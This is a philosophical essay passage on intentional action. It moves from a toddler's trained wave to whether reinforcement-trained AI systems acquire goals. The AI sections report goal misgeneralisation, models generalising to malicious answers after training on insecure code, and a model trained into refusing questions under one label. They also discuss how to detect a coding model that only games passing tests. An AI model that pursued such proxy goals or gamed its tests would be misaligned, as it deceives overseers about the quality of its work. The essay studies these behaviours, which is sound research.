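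Ludwig also objects that the account makes reasons depend too much on the past. Suppose you learned that someone had existed for only five minutes. If she opened a window, you would still say that she did it because she wanted fresh air, although she has no history of learning for the explanation to refer to. Dretske has to say that she had no such reason. He could accept this, since it is hard to know what to say about people who spring into existence, and Ludwig does not rest his case on the example. Still, people who ask why someone opened a window are rarely asking about her history of learning.

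Another difficulty is that beliefs don't have fixed effects. If Ludwig believes that you have insulted him, he may do nothing, return the insult, hit you, or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. If Anna saw the coat and hid her grandmother's shoes to stop her leaving, the recruitment of C to cause *waving* would not explain why she hid them. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a whole role, which it plays in combination with other beliefs and desires. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement then can't be the model, because it strengthens particular connections. This objection is weakest against the account of the shaped wave, which has one cue and one movement.

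Ludwig's deepest objection is that C becomes a belief only by coming to cause the wave, so the fact that it is a belief can't explain how it came to cause the wave. The explanation must be that C used to *indicate* coats, before it represented anything. A defender might say that mentioning the belief refers indirectly to those earlier facts, but Ludwig finds it mysterious why anyone would then mention beliefs at all. His objection is convincing against the claim that a belief produced the habit. Dretske can still make the more modest claim that there is a reason why Anna waves at coats. That claim is true, but it doesn't follow that this is her reason for waving.

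### Spiders, cats and lions

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that philosophers should stop looking for the mark of action in what happens before it. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and their movements take it where it is going. If somebody tied threads to the legs and pulled them, the legs would move but the spider would not be walking. Frankfurt thought the same contrast holds between a person raising her arm and somebody else lifting it. Since spiders don't have our higher faculties, the contrast can't depend on those faculties.

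The walking spider guides its movements. An agent guides a movement if she would correct it when something interfered. A driver coasting downhill is guiding the car even if he doesn't touch the wheel for a minute, because he is ready to steer. The correction must also come from the agent herself, not merely from a mechanism inside her, such as the one that adjusts her pupils. Frankfurt does not make it very clear what distinguishes the two.

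Anna is guiding her wave if, when her sleeve catches on a chair, she tugs it free and carries on waving. Ben could also correct the path of his hand perfectly without caring at all what the wave brings, so guiding a movement does not require goal-directed control in the sense that devaluation tests measure.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* also questions whether we can be sure that spiders don't have intentions. Some jumping spiders reach their prey by long detours, during which they lose sight of it. If these spiders have intentions, they can't be examples of agency without intention. This matters less for Tyler Burge, because his examples of "primitive agency" include single-celled organisms. Burge counts the coordinated swimming of a paramecium as something the whole organism does, though he doesn't suppose that it has beliefs or intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise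 allows that beings incapable of intentional action may be genuine agents. Burge's view therefore supports the claim that Anna *does* something when she waves, but not the claim that she does it intentionally.

Anscombe goes further when she allows that animals have intentions. She observes that we describe a cat just as we describe people acting intentionally, by saying what else it is doing *in* doing something. The cat is stalking a bird in crouching and slinking along, as the man at the pump is filling the cistern in moving his arm. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that her approach explains the difference between actions and mere movements better than recent theories of habitual action based on Frankfurt's idea of guidance.

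But people also say that a sunflower is turning in order to catch the light, so the form of the description isn't enough to show that the cat's behaviour is different. Mark Okrent offers a way to distinguish them in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, using the example of a lion hunting a buffalo. If she sees that the buffalo is upwind, she crouches in the high grass. If it is downwind and has not noticed her, she may circle round it. When she isn't hungry, she does neither. Okrent holds that such an animal acts for reasons, because its desires and perceptions together explain what it does. He excludes plants and wasps because, although their behaviour serves ends, they can't adapt flexibly to new conditions or correct their mistakes.

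Okrent quotes an opposing view that giving a reason means asserting something, so the reasons of a creature without language come from whoever is interpreting its behaviour. That seems wrong about the lion, because she would move downwind whether or not anyone was there to interpret her, and someone who knew what she wanted and what she saw could predict that she would.

The lion example also suggests watching what Anna does when her grandmother is looking the other way. She might call out or pull at the coat instead of waving. If she does, an onlooker who says that she was waving *to get a smile* is describing more than her training, because her family trained only the wave.

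### Davidson and Velleman on what is missing

Davidson would still have denied that she was acting intentionally. He held that an intentional action requires a belief, and that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty. Davidson thought that to be surprised, the man must notice the contrast between his earlier belief and his present one, and so think of the earlier one as mistaken. Davidson argued that people acquire the idea of a mistake by talking to others about a world they share. He concluded that a creature without language has no beliefs and does nothing intentionally.

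He also argued that beliefs come in large groups. A dog barking at the foot of an oak seems to believe that a cat went up the tree. But it is doubtful that the dog has any thought about *trees* unless it also believes a good deal about them, such as that they grow and burn.

Davidson's argument about surprise sets too high a standard for having beliefs. Few 3-year-olds can reliably answer questions about a false belief, yet a 3-year-old can explain that she is getting her boots because it's wet outside. If having beliefs required a secure grasp of what a false belief is, she would have none. Davidson could require only a rougher grasp, but then he would need to explain why a baby who stares at an unexpected event does not have it.

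Hurley (2003) argues in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", which is a better reply to the argument about groups of beliefs than insisting that dogs know a lot about trees. An animal might reason well about its companions but be unable to apply the same kind of reasoning to food. Its reasons can be its own, and it can make mistakes about them, even though it can't combine every thought with every other. Melis and Monsó defend a similar claim about belief in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, arguing that many animals respond to evidence without reflecting on it.

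Late in life, Davidson admitted that we have one vocabulary for mindless nature and another for thought, but none for what lies between them. Anna at 2 falls in between, and our lack of a word for her condition is not evidence that she has no reasons.

David Velleman has a term for some of these cases, purposeful activity, which he distinguishes from full action. He illustrates the distinction with a story Freud told about himself. Freud's sister remarked that his inkstand did not match his desk. Some hours later he swept its marble lid to the floor with a movement that looked clumsy but missed everything else on the desk. He concluded that he had broken it so that she would give him a better one. If Freud was right, a desire and a suitable belief caused and guided the movement. Velleman holds that it was purposeful activity but not full action, because Freud himself took no part in it.

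Velleman thinks an agent needs a further motive to take part, "a concern for acting in accordance with reasons" (quoted in Butterfill). This motive can oppose a desire that seems a poor reason for acting and support one that seems a good reason. A 2-year-old probably has no such concern, so on this view her wave is purposeful activity.

However, Velleman's lesser category contains very different cases. Freud did not know his own purpose and would have denied having it if asked. Anna's purpose is not hidden from her in that way. If she sees her grandmother, wants a smile and waves to get one, she lacks at most an attitude towards her own reasons. That may justify not holding her responsible, but it is a poor reason to deny that she waved on purpose.

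### Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks both sides have mistaken one kind of action for all action. On his view, actions that occur because they are reasonable need a different kind of explanation from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable.

In Butterfill's example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Suppose Sarah likes lilies and also appreciates any flowers at all. Either fact could make buying lilies sensible, but suppose only the first is Ashwin's reason. Butterfill's Mentalist explains this by what is in Ashwin's mind, such as his acting on the belief that Sarah likes lilies. The Teleologist explains it by the function of his action. On Ruth Millikan's version of this view, people buy lilies now because buying them has cheered people up before. If it worked because the recipients liked lilies, then Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's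 reason. On Rowland Stout's version, it depends on whether the action is suited to cheering Sarah up on condition that she likes lilies, whatever the action's history.

The Teleologist and the Mentalist need not disagree about any particular case. The Teleologist can define what Ashwin believes by the conditions under which his actions normally succeed, and the Mentalist can define those conditions by what he believes. They disagree about which of these explains the other. Butterfill proposes that the Teleologist is right about unreflective actions and the Mentalist about actions done for reasons.

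He argues that the Mentalist needs more than belief. Suppose Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him. His belief that she is rich keeps causing him to do her favours, even though he is convinced that favours put rich people off. Richard acts on his belief about her wealth, but her wealth is not his reason, because he thinks it counts against doing the favours. A consideration becomes an agent's reason through his mind only if he sees how it could justify what he does.

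Butterfill then has to show that unreflective actions are more than conditioned responses. To do so, he uses a rat experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. In his simplified account, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution, and the experimenters then make it ill so that it becomes averse to the solution. They keep it away from the solution until it is back at the lever. At first it presses as vigorously as a rat that likes sugar, but when some solution arrives, it recoils and stops. Butterfill argues that if associations controlled the pressing, the aversion should have reduced it from the start. He thinks the rat went on wanting sugar until it discovered its aversion.

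This doesn't contradict the finding that devaluation can reduce pressing at once, because Adams's rats had tasted the spoiled food again before they returned to the lever. But the vigorous pressing is weaker evidence for Butterfill's conclusion than he supposes, because a learner that relied on a stored average would do the same. The rats that pressed less before the lever had produced anything unpleasant are better evidence.

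He has another argument that does not depend on rats. Behaviour is purposive if having a goal could lead the agent to any of several actions and normally leads to the most appropriate one. It is hard to see why such behaviour should require awareness of reasons.

Butterfill argues against the Teleologist with the example of Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom's overtaking has a purpose, so it isn't a blind impulse, and it is irrational because of what he knows. The Teleologist identifies his reasons with the conditions under which his action normally succeeds, and these can't include the fact that Ayesha will be unimpressed. A Teleologist might reply that showing off, like a heart, has a function even when it fails, but this doesn't explain why Tom is irrational, because a heart can fail without being irrational.

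The examples of the rat and Tom make a good case that awareness of reasons is unnecessary for some purposive actions but makes a difference to others. They don't establish a sharp boundary between two kinds of action, since a child could come to appreciate her reasons gradually.

### Intending something else, or nothing in particular

According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, many versions of the standard story imply the Simple View, that a person does something intentionally only if she intended to do it. Bratman's best-known argument against this view concerns a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to guide a missile into a target in each. He knows that hitting either target ends both games and that he cannot hit both. Both targets are hard to hit, so he sensibly tries for each. He hits the left-hand one through skill, as he was trying to do.

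It seems clear that the player hit the target intentionally. On the Simple View, he must therefore have intended to hit it. Since he was going for the other target in exactly the same way, he must have intended to hit that as well. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together. That would be irrational, but he was not playing irrationally. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target in particular, though he hit one intentionally.

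A defender of the Simple View can deny that having two such intentions is always irrational, especially when an agent expects to fail at most of what he tries. Even if Bratman is right, the player, like the man who pumps the poisoned water, still intends something, such as to hit one of the two targets. The case does show that a critic can't argue from "Anna doesn't intend to get a smile" to "Anna isn't getting a smile intentionally" without considering what else she might intend.

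Adult skills and habits are more relevant to a child who has no plan in mind. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action can't always require prior thought, because people also think well or badly, so thinking would itself need prior thought. But he distinguished habits formed by drill, which a person performs the same way each time, from skills like that of a mountaineer crossing icy rocks, who adapts every step to what he finds. The shaped wave looks more like a drilled habit.

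Bill Pollard has also defended habits. On his view, a habitual action is one that the agent has repeated often and now performs without deliberating, but can still stop. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear without thinking about it, but would be surprised to hear that she hadn't done it on purpose.

In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) make the bolder claim that when someone acts skilfully without thinking about each movement, she has no intention or goal in mind that she acts to bring about. Their example is a girl learning to ride a bicycle with an adult running beside her. Once she can balance, the pedals and handlebars offer her new possibilities for action, and bends in the road prompt the right movements. If she thought about each adjustment of her body, she would fall off.

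This is right about each shift of her weight but not about the ride as a whole. She may be cycling to a friend's house, and that intention can guide her even when she isn't thinking about it. If the road is closed, for example, she will go another way.

These examples refute one argument against the status claim, that Anna can't be waving on purpose because she learned to wave by training and does it without thinking. The driver also learned to change gear by training and does it without thinking, yet she does it intentionally. But she can say what she is doing, can stop, and is usually changing gear as part of going somewhere, and any of these might be why her habit counts as intentional. Anna, at 13 months, can't say what she is doing. Her family could find out whether she can stop by whispering that the baby is asleep and holding out a hand to stop hers.

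### The wave at three stages

The following table applies each of the main views to Anna.

| View | Shaped response | Outcome-sensitive response | Announced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Has a reason | Has a reason | Has a reason, but the theory explains planning poorly |
| Frankfurt | Guided movement, if she corrects it | Guided movement | Intentional action, if deliberate |
| Burge | Primitive agency | At least primitive agency | More than primitive agency |
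| Anscombe | Intentional only if she is doing something further in waving | Intentional, as waving to get a smile | Intentional, and she can say so |
| Davidson | Not intentional | Not intentional before she has language | Intentional |
| Velleman | At most purposeful activity | Purposeful activity | Full action only if she cares about her reasons |
| Butterfill | Conditioned response | Unreflective purposive action | Possibly done for reasons |

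Much of the disagreement in the first two columns is about words. *questions about intentional action* (2009) lists several things a theory of intentional action might be about, including actions done for a reason, actions the agent does self-consciously and deliberately, and movements the agent guides. Frankfurt appears in the list twice because he used "intentional movement" for what an agent guides and "intentional action" for what she does deliberately. A spider guides its movements but does not act deliberately, and no discovery about spiders would settle which of these standards should define "intentional".

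The same goes for the shaped wave. Dretske and Butterfill could agree about how Ben's habit arose and what triggers it, and differ only on whether to call the cause of the habit a reason. In ordinary English, someone who waves "on purpose" has a purpose at the time, and Ben has none that explains his waving. The status claim is therefore false of his wave in the ordinary sense, though the wave is still something he does if he guides his hand.

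At the second stage, the facts favour the status claim. If the wave depends on what Anna expects from it and on whether she still wants that, she has a purpose that explains her waving now. She is getting a smile on purpose, though not necessarily saying goodbye on purpose. Davidson could accept this and still refuse to call her expectation a belief. His refusal would be only about terminology unless it came with a prediction that experiments could test, for example that a child without language can't recognise that she was wrong, or can't use what she has learned about waving in any new way.

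The announced plan raises a different factual question, which is whether the announcement or the plan behind it affects what happens later. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that even if Dretske can explain single pieces of behaviour, he has trouble with sequences whose parts make sense only as steps towards a goal, or only if we suppose that the agent will reach it. If Anna fetches a stool so that her grandmother will see her wave through the window, fetching it makes sense only because she is going to wave. Reinforcement could chain such steps together if her family had practised them with her. That explanation would be less likely if she had never used the stool for this before and, on hearing that her grandmother was leaving by the back door, dragged it to the kitchen window instead.

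## Goals acquired by artificial systems in training

Engineers who train an artificial system can record every behaviour they reward and exactly how each reward changes the system. Anna's family could not do this for her waves and their smiles. Engineers can also move or remove whatever earned the system its rewards, whereas nobody could make Anna tire of her grandmother's smiles. It should therefore be easier to find out what the system is trying to do, if anything, although the training record is less conclusive than one might expect.

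### From predicting text to earning rewards

A large language model starts by learning to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. This selects for matching what people have written, whether or not it is true.

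*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the training stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and rewarded answers become more likely, much as under the Bush-Mosteller rule. The reward may depend on human ratings or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

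Reinforcement selects for whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were correct, but no more likely to be correct.

### Butlin on functions and goals

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can give a system goals, while supervised learning cannot. He starts from Dretske's theory, which he thinks counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. If some pattern of activity inside it came to indicate pandas, and training made that pattern cause the answer "panda" for that reason, AlexNet would meet Dretske's conditions, as Anna does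 when she waves at a coat, even though it isn't trying to achieve anything by its answers.

Butlin explains that AlexNet's answers did not affect which picture came next, and the feedback gave the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs change its situation, and it receives only a reward as feedback. To do well, it may have to do something unrewarding now to get more reward later. Butlin holds that an agent's behaviour must come from a learning process sensitive to this instrumental value.

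A standard method called Q-learning shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. After acting, it corrects part of this error:

error = R + γQ′ − Q

R is the reward the system has just received, Q′ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a character in a game can pick up a pebble, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing. A coin worth 10 points is behind the door. In this example, γ is 0.9, each correction removes half the error, and every estimate starts at 0.

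The first time the character opens the door and takes the coin, the estimate for taking the coin rises to 5, but the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. The second time, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, which is more than the pebble can be worth. Opening the door has gained value because of what it leads to, which partly answers the complaint that Dretske can't explain steps towards a goal. The character needs practice, whereas Anna could drag her stool to a new window without any. Butlin also counts systems as agents if they learn how their surroundings work and use this knowledge to look ahead, and these could manage with less practice.

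On this view, learning can give functions to a system's parts and goals to the whole system. Like a heart, AlexNet's panda pattern has a function because its effects explain why it was preserved, in this case by training. A system has a goal when it produces outputs because outputs of that kind have contributed to reward over a series of interactions.

Butlin distinguishes having a goal in this sense from goal-directed control. A Q-learning system relies on stored values, so it would fail a devaluation test, as Ben does, but it would still have a goal in Butlin's sense.

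A model that only predicts text has no goals on this account, because its predictions during training do not affect what it reads next. Butlin mentions models that later undergo reinforcement learning, but does not say whether they have goals. For a model that learns from ratings of single replies, his criterion seems to depend on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, early words can become more likely because they make a good ending possible. If the whole reply is one output, it does not affect any later step, and the training resembles finding out which of several levers gives the most reward. Butlin denies that systems for solving such problems are generally agents. A model trained on long tasks, such as repairing a program, has goals by Butlin's criterion however outputs are counted, because each command changes the files it reads next.

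### Whose purposes are they?

One objection is that these purposes belong only to the designers. A thermostat is for keeping a room warm, but only because people want warm rooms. Philosophers make a similar distinction between original and derived intentionality. *The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts) describes original intentionality as human and derived intentionality as what our texts and machines get from us. Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

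Learning weakens the objection. A Q-learning system learns its estimates from experience, so its designers need not know that the door is worth opening. They decided that coins earn points, just as Anna's father decided which movements to praise. He wanted her to be polite, but it doesn't follow that politeness is her purpose or that she has no purpose. Her liking for smiles presumably comes from natural selection, but it is still hers. A critic could reply that smiles matter to Anna and that points don't matter to a program. That may be true, but it is a different objection, because it would apply even to a program that nobody had designed.

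A system can skilfully pursue something its designers did not want, which is a more direct problem for the claim that its purposes are *only* theirs.

### Rewards that fit more than one goal

The best-known example is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses it. A program learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going to the end.

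The rewards in training fitted two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, and the program learned the wrong one. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from an ordinary breakdown because the program still played competently. A program trained with coins in many different places learned to go for the coin.

Brown and Young studied what decides between such goals. They trained 108 programs to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the program reached first. The programs hadn't been trained on such choices, but their preferences were fairly consistent. Scores given to each object correctly predicted the preferred one in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing.

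The program usually relied more on shape than on colour, although both were equally reliable guides to a single target. Its preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, the program learned less about the new target's other feature, so reversing the order of training could change what it later pursued. Predicting a system's goal therefore requires knowing what it learns most easily and what it learned earlier, as well as what earned the reward.

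These programs were not language models, but Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure in one in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while the other did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. At first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to the A questions, without rewarding either character's name.

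Accuracy on the A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and accuracy on the B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero. Reinforcement had favoured the character that answered A questions, and that character refused B questions. The result shows that rewarding a model for answering questions under one label can make it fail completely on the same questions under another, even though it is able to answer them. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates a character that answers one set and refuses the other, because the researchers deliberately built that division into the model.

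### Asking for unwanted behaviour

Training a commercial model can also teach it more than the developers want. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learns from examples of insecure computer code, it becomes more likely to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) found the same effect with examples that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They reduced the effect by asking the model for the unwanted behaviour during training.

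Their simplest experiment used harmless behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capitals, and it then answered other questions the same way. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and left the answers unchanged. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

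Similarly, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code greatly reduced malicious answers later, although the model still wrote insecure code. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that the method worked in four settings. Instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also better prevented the model from learning it.

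The meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues tried a similar instruction that mentioned writing code but didn't mention making errors, and it didn't help. They also taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals.

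This may depend on the description under which the model learns the behaviour. An answer in Spanish can be described as speaking Spanish or as doing what the instruction asks. When trained without the instruction, the model learns to speak Spanish generally. When trained with it, the model may learn little about when to speak Spanish, because it already follows instructions. Similarly, if Anna's father had said "Wave!" whenever a visitor put on a coat, she might have learned to wave when told to and ignored coats when he was silent.

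However, the word "Wave!" could simply have become the stimulus for a habit. Tan and colleagues also have an explanation that does not require the model to think about what it is doing. They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. Suppose the probability p that the model would answer in Spanish is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. In the simplest case, the pressure is proportional to 1 − p, the same gap as in the Bush-Mosteller rule. The instruction reduces this gap from 0.99 to 0.05, so the pressure is about a twentieth as strong.

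*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supports this simpler explanation with a method that uses no instruction. The researchers attach extra weights that already produce the unwanted trait, and keep these weights fixed while the model trains. The method strongly suppresses the trait, but preserves less of the desired behaviour than an instruction does. Inoculation shows that a description of the behaviour can change what a model learns from identical answers. Since inoculation also works without a description, it doesn't show that a model thinks of its behaviour under one.

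The trained model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues could elicit it with other instructions, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that it can appear even under unrelated ones. Tan and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning in their experiments, but they cite a study by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues in which a similar method helped in reinforcement learning.

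### A formal definition of intention

Ward and colleagues offer a way to work out what a system intends. They define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from prior intentions and from intending as a mental state. Roughly, an agent acts with the intention of causing an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action was also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

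Suppose Anna values a smile at 5 and the effort of waving at −1. Waving gets her a smile, so it is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and sitting still is worth 0. If sitting still were guaranteed to bring the same smile, it would be worth 5, more than waving, so she waves with the intention of getting a smile. Suppose her waving also wakes the cat, which she doesn't care about. If sitting still were guaranteed to wake the cat, it would still be worth 0, less than waving, so she does not intend to wake it.

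The full definition also covers outcomes that matter only together or only in some circumstances. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action from what the agent observes. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome O in the actual circumstances if three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to a set of outcomes, Y. Each outcome in Y has its own set of circumstances in which we hold it fixed, and O's set includes the actual circumstances.
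2. The agent could have followed another policy, π̂, for which

   E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

3. No smaller set of outcomes, and no smaller set of circumstances for any of them, would satisfy condition 2.

U is the agent's total utility and E is its expected value, both calculated from the agent's own beliefs about the world. The third condition excludes the cat's waking from what Anna intends, because sitting still would be good enough if the smile alone were guaranteed. If waving instead brings a smile and a biscuit worth 2 each, it is worth 3 after subtracting 1 for the effort. Sitting still would be worth only 2 if just one of them were guaranteed, but 4 if both were, so Anna intends both.

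Outcome devaluation makes the outcome worthless, whereas in this definition the outcome is supplied by other means. In the first example, either change removes Anna's reason to wave. If smiles are worth 0, waving is worth −1. If she gets smiles whether or not she waves, sitting still is worth 5 and waving only 4. The definition is closer to contingency degradation, in which a rat gets the same food whether or not it presses the lever. Unlike a devaluation test, it allows the agent's behaviour to change by any process. If Ben got smiles whatever he did, he might slowly learn by trial and error that sitting still works just as well. A devaluation test prevents such learning by withholding the outcome.

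Since a program's beliefs and utilities are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every outcome the observer might fix and chooses an action over the alternative only when it is strictly better.

When researchers put the coin directly in front of the first CoinRun program, it still went to the end of the level. By this test, the program did not intend to get the coin, or at least the coin was not a sufficient reason for going to the end. The program that had trained with coins in many places passed the test because it stopped heading for the end.

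Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. In a game where it had to get the user to say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

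In another conversation, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to harmlessness. In either case, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already knew how to make the explosive.

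The test is also easy to pass. For GPT-4, Ward and colleagues count a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it turns off the heating if somebody lights a fire. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. They say it is unclear how closely a language model resembles one.

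### Measuring intention in bits

Pandžić and colleagues avoid beliefs and utilities altogether. They want to recognise intentional action in both animals and machines from the statistical relations between actions and events. On their proposal, intentional action is a matter of degree and has five features:

- **Conflict:** the circumstances leave it uncertain which action will follow.
- **Control:** the action occurs despite events that made it less likely.
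- **Memory:** past actions help to predict the next one.
- **Endogeny:** no single event tells an observer much about the next action.
- **Complexity:** events taken together predict the action better than they do separately.

Suppose Anna waves if her mother or her grandmother puts on a coat, but not if both do, because then Anna is going out too. If each woman independently puts on a coat half the time, knowing about one coat doesn't help predict the wave, but knowing about both lets us predict it perfectly. This gives 1 bit of complexity, the most possible with two actions. But it leaves no uncertainty about what Anna will do, so conflict is 0. When both measures use the same events, a high score on one limits the other, and the proposal has no rule for balancing them.

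More seriously, none of the measures tests whether an action depends on its outcome, so Anna and Ben get the same scores if they wave on exactly the same occasions. Pandžić and colleagues use memory as a substitute for detecting goals. They predict that systems which plan with a model of their surroundings will score higher than systems without one, but have not yet tested this.

### Which systems meet which criterion

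The following table applies Butlin's criterion and gives the results of Ward and colleagues' behavioural test.

| System | Has a goal, by Butlin's criterion | Result of the behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Ward and colleagues did not test it |
| Model that only predicts text | No | Ward and colleagues did not test it |
| CoinRun program, coin always at the end | Yes | Does not intend to get the coin |
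| CoinRun program, coins in many places | Yes | Intends to get the coin |
| GPT-4 | Depends on what counts as one output | Passes in a few conversations, with one doubtful result |
| Language model trained on long tasks | Yes | Ward and colleagues did not test it |

The last row matters most for current systems that write and repair programs. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a program passes a set of tests. This reward fits two goals, producing a working program and passing the tests, just as the reward in CoinRun fitted both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. To tell which goal the model has, researchers could make the tests pass automatically while leaving an obvious fault in the program. If the model notices the fault but leaves it, it was probably working only to pass the tests, but if it repairs the fault, it probably had a further goal. The researchers should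 alter the actual tests and let the model run them, because announcing the change in the instructions might affect the model in other ways, as mentioning the explosive did with GPT-4.

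## Whether language models have intentions they can report

A language model can write "I'll fix the bug and then run the tests", which has the form of a first-person intention, but it could produce that sentence without having one. If a model does have something like a first-person intention, some inner state should settle what it will do, control how it does it, and be available when it reports what it is doing. Researchers have looked for each of these features, mostly in separate experiments. Unlike psychologists who study children, they can change a model's inner state directly and observe the effect.

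### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet, although it writes one word at a time and could look for a rhyme only at the end. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The Anthropic researchers examined its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, they found activity that represented the word "rabbit".

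They then changed this activity to test whether it affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also inserted activity for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing a random sample of 25 poems, and it ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. They found this kind of planning in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

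The change to the middle of the line is more informative than the change of rhyme, because the words "like a" lead up to "rabbit" but not to "habit". The model wrote them because it was going to end the line with "rabbit", much as Anna fetches a stool because she is going to wave.

Maar and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce this result, because the model is not public. They tried a simpler method, steering, on 23 public models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged its activations at the end of lines of each kind and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then added 1.5 times this difference at the end of a new line. If one activation averaged 3 for "pain" and 1 for "sick", they would add 1.5 × 2 = 3 to it. One model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring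 above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In general, steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models produced the right one.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the second line prepares for the rhyme by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the models complete what was left. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though the text no longer included the word it was supposed to rhyme with.

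Maar and colleagues conclude that even the smallest models plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that only Qwen-3 models with at least 14 billion weights consistently succeeded on simple tasks such as choosing "an" to prepare for "accountant". The two results may be compatible, since aiming for a sound is easier than aiming for a specific word. Both teams rightly require evidence that the inner state causes the later word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes such evidence from the weaker finding that a researcher can predict the word from the model's activations. Similarly, a woman's flushed face may let her friends predict that she is about to shout, even though the flush doesn't cause the shout.

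This is good evidence of control, but it is less clear that the model had settled on a word. The Anthropic researchers found activity for "habit" as well as "rabbit" at the end of the first line, which looks more like a shortlist than a decision. On Bratman's account, an intention also resists reconsideration. One could test for this by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the second line and seeing whether the model finds another way to reach "rabbit".

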